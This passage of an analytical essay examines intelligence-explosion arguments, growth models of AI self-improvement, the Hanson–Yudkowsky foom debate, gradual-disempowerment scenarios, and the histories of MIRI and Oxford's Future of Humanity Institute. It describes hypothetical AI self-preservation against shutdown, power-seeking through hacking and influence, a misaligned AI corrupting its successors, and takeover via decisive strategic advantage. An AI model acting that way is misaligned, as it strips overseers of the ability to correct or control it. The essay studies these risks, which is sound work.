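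For the last step, suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount δ. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, this machine can design one that is better by δ again, and so on, until the total passes whatever level counts as superintelligence. The logic is sound, so nearly all the doubt is about the thesis. If a gain of 10% led to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would rise by only about 21% in total. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue.

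Chalmers also acknowledged that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so he limited it to scales that roughly match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he restated the argument without the word. This version needs only an ability that makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities then grow explosively only if they are correlated with that one. The argument for catastrophe must therefore assume that skill at programming brings skill at things like science, persuasion or war, because a machine that only wrote better and better programs could not defeat anybody.

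Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a lack of interest. An AI+ might also refuse to build a successor if it saw that doing so was against its interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle, ahead of any limit on intelligence. But when he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not attempt one, because a foreign power might then develop such systems first.

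### Why the machine might do harm

Nothing so far implies that a superintelligence would hurt anyone. Bostrom supplied the missing step with two claims in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake. His usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is easiest to accept for readers who agree with David Hume that reason tells people how to get what they want but not what to want. Followers of Kant, who think that moral requirements come from reason itself, can reject it. As Thorstad mentions, a machine that reasons better in general might also reason better about morality, though it would still have to care about the answer.

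Orthogonality implies only that paperclip maximisers are possible, not that anyone will build one. The argument therefore also needs evidence that builders will find it hard to specify the right goal or to make a machine adopt it. The difficulty may depend on how they build the machine. Chalmers expected an AI based on a copied or enhanced human brain to keep roughly human values, including their faults, but thought a machine designed from scratch might not.

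The second claim is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom developed from work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Some things are useful for almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, and having better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that such a machine doesn't need to hate people to harm them.

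These reasons are weaker than they look. A machine that wants exactly ten paperclips gains little from conquering the planet, and one that would lose a fight with its makers has good reason to cooperate, since they would switch it off after a failed revolt. Instrumental convergence leads to catastrophe only when the machine is strong enough to win, and the intelligence explosion is supposed to give it that strength.

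### What the speed adds

Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. A fast takeoff would surprise people, and even a moderate one would leave little time to write laws or finish research on alignment. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that when AI improves AI, dangerous abilities probably arrive faster, while companies deliberate and societies respond at roughly their old pace.

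Speed would also turn a small lead into a large one. If one project is a few months ahead when progress becomes very fast, its rivals may be too far behind to catch up by the time they reach the same point. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. It could let the leading system form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

People normally make dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. If AI improved slowly, some moderately capable system would misbehave, its makers would find out why, and the next system would be safer. Large jumps between systems remove the chance to learn this way. The 2026 Forethought paper adds that a single misaligned AI working on its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. Without an intelligence explosion, the premises about AI goals may still be true, but they describe a more ordinary engineering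 problem that people can work on by trial and error.

### A model of the feedback loop

Researchers have recently built models to try to determine when AI self-improvement speeds up and when it fades. Let S be the level of AI software and R the cumulative research effort put into it. Suppose that S = R<sup>r</sup>, so that S doubles r times whenever R doubles. Suppose also that AI does the research, so that new effort is added at a rate proportional to S.

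To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the last. Since the AI has also become twice as productive, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
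|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48 | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 40 months |

In all three rows, each doubling takes more effort than the last. The shape of growth depends on whether the AI improves faster than research gets harder. At r = 0.5 it improves more slowly, and software progress follows a straight line. At r = 1 the two effects balance and growth is exponential. At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 41 months, which no real process could do. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that r would eventually fall below 1 as the technology approached its physical limits, so the acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve.

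The same equations can be applied to two projects on the same curve, one three months behind the other. At r = 1, the leader's software is always about 19% better. At r = 2, the gap starts at about 16%, but one month before the 41-month limit the leader's software is 16 times better. At r = 0.5, the relative gap keeps shrinking. A decisive lead is therefore much more plausible if r is above 1, provided that the slower project cannot copy the faster one.

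In Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence*, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a further unit of improvement takes. In the terms used above, if the AI supplies all of this effort, optimization power is proportional to S and recalcitrance to S<sup>1/r − 1</sup>. Recalcitrance is then constant at r = 1, rises with S at r = 0.5, and falls at r = 2.

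Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/S. This is a very strong assumption, since even an enormous r would not quite produce it. Thorstad reports that, with Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked for models like these, which hardly existed at the time. He framed the problem as one of returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of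 other atoms. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky said he did not mean this as an argument by analogy, but it does separate the size of the return from how long it takes to arrive, which people easily confuse. An AI gets its returns at once if it rewrites its own software or takes over more computers, but late if it has to wait for new chip factories.

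Yudkowsky described three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more thinking brings only linear gains, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself until it can design its own molecular factories. He favoured the explosion, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The timing suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve, which is some evidence against a fizzle, but we can't infer from it how hard they are to engineer.

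The model with r belongs to a later group of papers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether better software alone could sustain an explosion if computer hardware stayed fixed. In its simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same computers can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and then 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the endless series adds up to 8 months.

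A fizzle can also be fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before slowing down. A society could have trouble coping with such rapid change.

The 2026 Forethought paper corrects a mistake in equations of this kind, which treat improvement as continuous. In reality, people or AI systems have to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next one. If that cycle can never be shorter than, say, a week, a year contains a finite number of cycles, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by a fixed date. The sum in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay reached infinity only because each cycle took half as long as the last. This correction weakens the case for a literal singularity more than the case for danger, since no premise about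 harm requires infinite intelligence.

### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else, an event they called "foom". They debated again in person in 2011, and by then neither had persuaded the other. The book that collects their posts also includes a transcript of the 2011 debate and guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

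They both thought that machines would one day transform the world at unprecedented speed. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to do most of the work, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. But they disagreed about whether the growth would be local, meaning confined to one machine or team, or spread across an economy in which many people own, trade and copy the technology.

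Hanson started from the history of farming and industry. Each had made growth much faster, and although some places gained more than others, no single village or factory outgrew the rest of humanity. In his view, useful inventions spread to competitors, and most progress comes from many small improvements that different people make and trade. He thought a capable mind would need a vast stock of knowledge, which no team could build up alone. He also distrusted Yudkowsky's method. Economists had tested their ideas about growth on many ordinary cases, he argued, but concepts such as "optimization power" had no such record, so people should be slow to base a startling forecast on them.

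Yudkowsky thought the history of economic growth was the wrong evidence because the same kind of brain had produced all of it. People invented farming, science and computers, but they never used these inventions to enlarge their brains or change how their neurons work. An AI could make similar changes to itself. He pointed to the evolution of humans from apes, in which fairly small changes to the brain gave one species control of the planet without any trade with the others. A few deep insights might give a machine similar control, and it would have no need to share them.

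If Hanson is right, a badly designed AI will be one of many, other AIs and human institutions can restrain it, and its victims can turn to the courts and police. If Yudkowsky is right, the outcome depends entirely on the goals of the first successful machine. In the example of two projects three months apart, Yudkowsky in effect assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader, while Hanson assumes it can.

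Later events partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, but general learning methods worked far better, as Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight would suggest. However, these methods needed enormous amounts of text and computing power, and several companies built comparable systems at about the same time, which is closer to Hanson's picture. None of this refutes a local explosion, since Yudkowsky expected it only after AI became good at improving itself. Yudkowsky later described the 2013 paper as a compact successor to the debate. In it he attributes the "combustion" future to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed this was a fair account.

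### Thorstad's objections and how people can answer them

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea. But he disputes the assumption that growth in machine intelligence will then accelerate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that its defenders must support with extraordinary evidence.

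Much of Thorstad's case rests on the observation that good ideas become harder to find, because the easiest ones are found first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only because companies and governments spent vastly more on research as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from the people working on it.

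Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a program's work became infinitely fast but the last tenth stayed as slow as before, the whole program would run only ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories also take time to build, and transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, which leaves limited room to shrink them.

Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains in performance.

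Thorstad then turns to the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person: a small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without inventing anything similar. Both replies seem right. Thorstad also shows that Bostrom misread Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort behind better chips had risen enormously.

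Diminishing returns alone do not refute an intelligence explosion, because the model with r already includes them. Thorstad's own example shows this. If chip technology doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled roughly 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Chip technology therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, and Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5 for chips before adjusting it. So r was far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Growth did not explode, because people did the research and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers, as they might if the researchers were AI systems.

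The answer to bottlenecks is less complete. Forethought's 2025 paper considers two: a fixed stock of computers can run only a limited number of experiments, and training a new system takes months. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient in the past, which suggests but does not prove that they could keep loosening these limits. Even if the limits hold, progress may still be dangerously fast. In Thorstad's example the program still becomes ten times faster, and a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

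Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess's Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. As the 2026 paper from Forethought points out, linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in those odds, and neither scale is obviously correct. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't help Chalmers much, because nobody has found the scale he needed, on which equal steps in intelligence bring equal steps in design ability.

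Both sides can use the history of world population. Davidson and colleagues note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas, and better farming fed more people, so a feedback loop sustained accelerating growth for two thousand years. Thorstad uses the same history as a warning. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the numbers and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they put in their paper's title. World population is now a little over eight billion. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, which looks more like one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters than a physical limit.

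Thorstad's critique therefore shows that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given good grounds to expect an explosion, but it does not show that r is below 1. Some estimates of r from data are above 1 and others are below it. He is also right that r has to stay above 1 for many doublings, which measurements taken today cannot guarantee.

### Catastrophe without an explosion

If an intelligence explosion is doubtful, people who worry about AI can try to argue that a catastrophe could happen without one. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known argument of this kind in 2021. He dropped rapid self-improvement and the single decisive lead but kept misaligned goals and instrumental convergence. In his account, AI systems that can plan and act in the world gradually become common. Some seek power by ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence over people, until humanity as a whole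 has lost control. He first put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%.

Thorstad approves of such attempts but thinks they have more to prove. Slower progress gives people time to react and rivals time to catch up, so it is harder to see how AI systems would come to dominate. Systems with ordinary powers can do great damage, but extinction or permanent ruin is much harder to cause. Thorstad notes that a growing number of experts think even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of causing either. If the danger is also further off, safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and better-informed generations could do the work instead.

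Two papers from 2025 drop much more of the argument. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Her accumulative scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any news and whose economy is already in trouble might not survive a cyberattack that it would once have withstood. If enough such failures set each other off, the collapse could be irreversible.

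Kasirzadeh's scenario does not depend on any of the premises about an explosion. It needs no single leading machine and no machine with its own goals, so it does not rely on orthogonality or instrumental convergence either. Even human-level AI is unnecessary, since people can already use existing systems for manipulation and surveillance. Of the seven premises listed at the start, the scenario keeps only a changed form of the last, that at some point people can no longer repair the damage.

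In "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues keep the premise that AI will do most kinds of work better than human experts, but not the premise that it will then quickly far surpass them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to listen to other people, and voting and consumer choice have much less influence. Replacing people may look sensible to each company or government, because those that refuse will fall behind. People could lose power this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

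The paper differs from the older argument in more than speed, because alignment as people usually define it would not prevent this outcome. The danger in the older argument is a machine that disobeys, but here obedient machines can leave most people without any influence over their own future. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how permanent it is and on how much of humanity's potential lies in people running their own affairs.

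Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers describe people who hardly fight back. The papers' feedback loops all make things worse, and none represents strikes, new laws, consumer boycotts or the rise of hostile political movements. People have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Simple growth models have a similar problem, because they extend a curve without accounting for people who might want to stop it. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would run smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could happen, because on Kulveit and colleagues' account the powers people would be losing include striking and voting a government out. Resistance would therefore have to come while employers and states still needed people.

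Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and governments, companies and protesters may similarly act on what they think AI is about to become.

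## What the records of institutes, forums and conferences show

Many of the people behind these arguments had already discussed them in the 1990s on a mailing list run by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. The list's users called themselves Extropians. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a new copy of the archive, notable members included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Anders Sandberg was also a member.

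### The Extropians, the Singularitarians and SL4

In September 1998, Hanson used the Extropians list to test Vinge's idea. He thought that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people seldom examined any one claim for long. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment, that 13 did, and that Vinge then replied. Anyone could join in on the list for two weeks. Those invited included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Drexler and I. J. Good, who was 81, as well as the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian. The discussion took place four years before Bostrom's paper on existential risk and seven years before he had an institute.

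*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of the exchange. Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for a few more years, and people would find the resulting progress harder to understand than earlier advances. He already distinguished between a "hard takeoff", a "soft takeoff" and no singularity at all. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff in a finely distributed computer network. The second most likely, in his view, was that nothing much would happen because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

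The programmer Hal Finney questioned the idea that people can know nothing about superhuman minds. He wrote that a butterfly does not understand people but does avoid large animals, which is all it needs to get right about people. Humans might similarly foresee a few simple facts about such minds.

The Extropians shared an interest in the singularity but had little shared doctrine about it. Hanson ended by admitting that he had not found the definite theory he had expected, one that people could criticise. To him, Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Hanson also complained that many people foresaw fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it.

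Yudkowsky wanted a smaller group that would act. In March 1999 he launched his Singularitarian mailing list, which he announced under the heading *LIST*. Its charter describes people who want to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", restricts membership and excludes "futuristic debate". On 1 January 2000, he told the Extropians in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that his "Plan to Singularity" was open to the public. He hoped open-source work on AI would start a whole industry, and his target date was 2010 if the work began soon.

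A month later Yudkowsky had another mailing list, SL4, for discussing superintelligent AI, transhumanism and existential risk. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale that ranks ideas about the future by how startling people find them. SL4 stayed close to the extropians. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, invited people from outside SL4 to join the list's first live chat, which ran on one of the Extropy Institute's servers.

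### An institute to build the Singularity

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in 2000, though some secondary histories say 2005. Yudkowsky founded it with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list. A note he added to the "Plan to Singularity" dates its creation to July 2000. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians on 8 April 2001 that the Institute had become a tax-exempt charity, so it already existed by then. The 2005 date may come from the Institute's move from the Atlanta area to California in February of that year, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records.

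The founders of the Singularity Institute meant to build a superintelligent machine themselves. Yudkowsky also sent the news of its tax-exempt status to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded. That version, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, states that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose is to "directly implement the Singularity". Its staff would design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself, which would become the first AI beyond human level.

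The Institute, later renamed MIRI, explains in a January 2024 strategy update that its founders wanted to speed up smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute shifted its focus from building such an AI to alignment, in order to prevent a dangerous one.

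The older documents suggest a slower change. By April 2001 the Institute was already working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, and urging other AI projects to do the same. It also didn't give up trying to build AI in 2003. The table shows how the Institute's stated purpose changed, mostly as Timelines Wiki reports it.

| Period | What the Institute said it was for |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | To create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
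| From 2007 | To develop safe, stable and self-modifying artificial general intelligence |
| 2010–2012 | To develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
| From 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and to build one "as necessary" |
| From 2023 | To seek, above all, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI |

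The Institute did not include human survival in its official purpose until 2010, and in 2013 that purpose still included the option of building a superintelligence. In 2008 the Institute supported OpenCog, an open-source project to create general AI. Ben Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research, led the project.

The turn around 2003 was probably a decision to work on safety first and build the machine afterwards. The Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), fits this reading. Writing to supporters in May 2004 as the new executive director, Emerson still announces a project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence. But he adds that the Institute will not start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until it has proof that the result will be good for all of humanity. Bostrom had introduced the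 term "existential risk" only two years earlier. The project had to wait because the theory of Friendliness was unfinished. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky.

The bulletin also shows who cared about the subject in 2004 and how little money they had. In March and April the Institute received about $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each. The Institute was trying to raise up to $20,000 to pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a "subsistence salary". Volunteers met every Sunday in a chat room and were planning a website to criticise Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in time for the film *I, Robot*.

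Emerson printed an endorsement by Sandberg, who praised the Institute as one of the few organisations studying how to design a mind's motives, and a quotation from Kurzweil about managing the peril of new technology. The Institute was also sponsoring that summer's conference of the World Transhumanist Association in Toronto, whose speakers included the association's chair, Nick Bostrom. Within two years, Bostrom and Sandberg were both working at Oxford's new institute.

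### The Singularity Summits and the people who paid

The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–2006 and joined the Institute's board of advisors. In May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University. It held one every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke at the last one, so the conference still included both hopeful and fearful views of the singularity twelve years after Yudkowsky had founded the Institute.

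In the winter of 2010–2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and Evans, the main donor of 2004, offered to match another $125,000. The Institute's funds had already grown by November 2009, when an intern found signs that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, far more than the Institute had hoped to raise for Yudkowsky five years before.

The Summits also interested people outside these circles. GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, had started with global poverty. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) told its readers that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the same post, GiveWell said it planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged readers to go too.

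Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, questioned the Institute's staff in February 2011 and corresponded with Tallinn that spring. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong, a blog founded by Yudkowsky. Yet Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he later co-founded, gave the Institute $500,000 in 2016 and more than $14.7 million in total by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

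Here, an institute inside the singularity world received money from outside it. Karnofsky had thought the risks serious before he went to the Summit, and he still found fault with the Institute two years afterwards, so the dates do not establish that he changed his mind there.

### Giving up the name

In December 2012, Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that the Institute had agreed to change its name as part of the deal, but it had not yet chosen a new one. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Histories that date the change of name to 2012 probably do so because of the sale of the Summit.

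MIRI (2013) gave a commercial reason for changing its name, saying that two organisations with "Singularity" in their names would have confused people. Timelines Wiki describes the change as a way of keeping a distance from broader talk of the singularity, which goes beyond the announcement but has some support. When the staff did market research, researchers told them it could feel awkward to work somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The staff also liked how the new name fitted their move toward technical research. They insisted that the mission was the same and that supporters fond of the old name would get used to the new one.

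The sale and the new name were part of a larger plan to focus on research. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, wrote in the December newsletter that the Institute had gathered enough supporters to "Pivot to Research", and that qualified researchers were now available if it could afford them. On its new website, MIRI called this a shift away from "movement-building". So the Institute had treated the Summits partly as a way to find people, and it sold the Summits when it thought it had found enough.

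Muehlhauser's successors were less satisfied with the results. After 2013, MIRI worked on the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave, and in 2017 it began a second programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". The staff spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

MIRI settled on a new strategy in 2023 and announced it in January 2024. Research would continue, but policy and public communication would probably come first. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. The way ordinary people and officials reacted to the arguments after the release of ChatGPT had pleasantly surprised them. At a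 forum in the US Senate, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

MIRI, which had set out to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible, was now asking the world to stop. But in a footnote to its strategy update, it wrote that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to the smarter beings who resulted. Vinge had hoped in 1993 that amplified human intelligence might be a safer route than AI, and the idea would not have seemed strange to the Extropians. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in another footnote. She thought technical research aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

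### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who called the twenty-first century a "make or break century". Martin gave Oxford over £70 million in all, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Ough writes that, according to FHI legend, Bostrom happened to sit next to Martin at a dinner for donors.

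Sandberg, who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, shows in his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it did not begin as a centre for AI safety. Its first website promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, funded by the EU from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of improving human abilities, especially thinking. That was a transhumanist subject, though the institute's staff treated it as a branch of applied ethics. They also organised a workshop on copying brains into computers in 2007 and published a research plan for it in 2008.

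Lack of money helped keep AI in the background. Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers, and they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. Sandberg admits they sometimes did less relevant research to pay the bills.

In November 2006, FHI, at Oxford, started a group blog called Overcoming Bias, about rationality and the future. Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky both wrote for it, and in late 2008 they debated a local intelligence explosion there. The blog later became Hanson's own. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, where any member could post, and many of its readers came from Overcoming Bias. LessWrong in turn supplied recruits to the Singularity Institute in California, and many of the people who joined its visiting fellows programme had first heard of it on the site.

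Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The conference was meant to bring together the scattered people who studied threats to humanity, and AI was one of several topics, which also included asteroids. The book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited came out the same year and covers the same mix of topics. In these years, existential risk research at Oxford covered more than the singularity.

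AI gradually came to dominate FHI's work. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI, and circulated an early manuscript of the book among the participants. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke there. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and Drexler joined in 2011. By then FHI's work on human enhancement was ending, because enhancement seemed likely to have much smaller effects in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes.

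Sandberg writes that FHI's members had talked about the danger from AI for years and that it had always been among the risks that worried them most. This is plausible, since Bostrom had written about superintelligence in 1997. But FHI's hiring and conferences show an institutional commitment only from about 2011, when FHI was six years old.

### FHI's money and its closure

From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created. Amlin, a reinsurance company, provided 20% for a joint study of how insurers using the same catastrophe models might all make the same mistake. Private donors gave the remaining 20%. The sums Sandberg lists total a little over £4 million, apparently excluding some research grants, such as the EU's.

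Very little of that money can have depended on a belief in an intelligence explosion, because Martin worried about many interlocking problems and Amlin wanted better models of risk. The Singularity Institute's supporters, by contrast, gave to the "Singularity Challenge". The two institutes later had the same main source of money, but they had shared people long before that.

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what FHI had received from its main funders in its first eleven years, and at the time it was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, with teams on AI safety, AI governance and biological risk. Much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty first limited and then froze hiring.

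Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, and the best junior researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI's staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into their account after everyone had approved it, and they named that amount of administrative effort "the Oxford".

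The faculty also had complaints about FHI. Ough explains that its members valued papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI's staff valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty responsible for it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. FHI's staff used the wrong email program, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the bills. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to manage FHI, later wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university.

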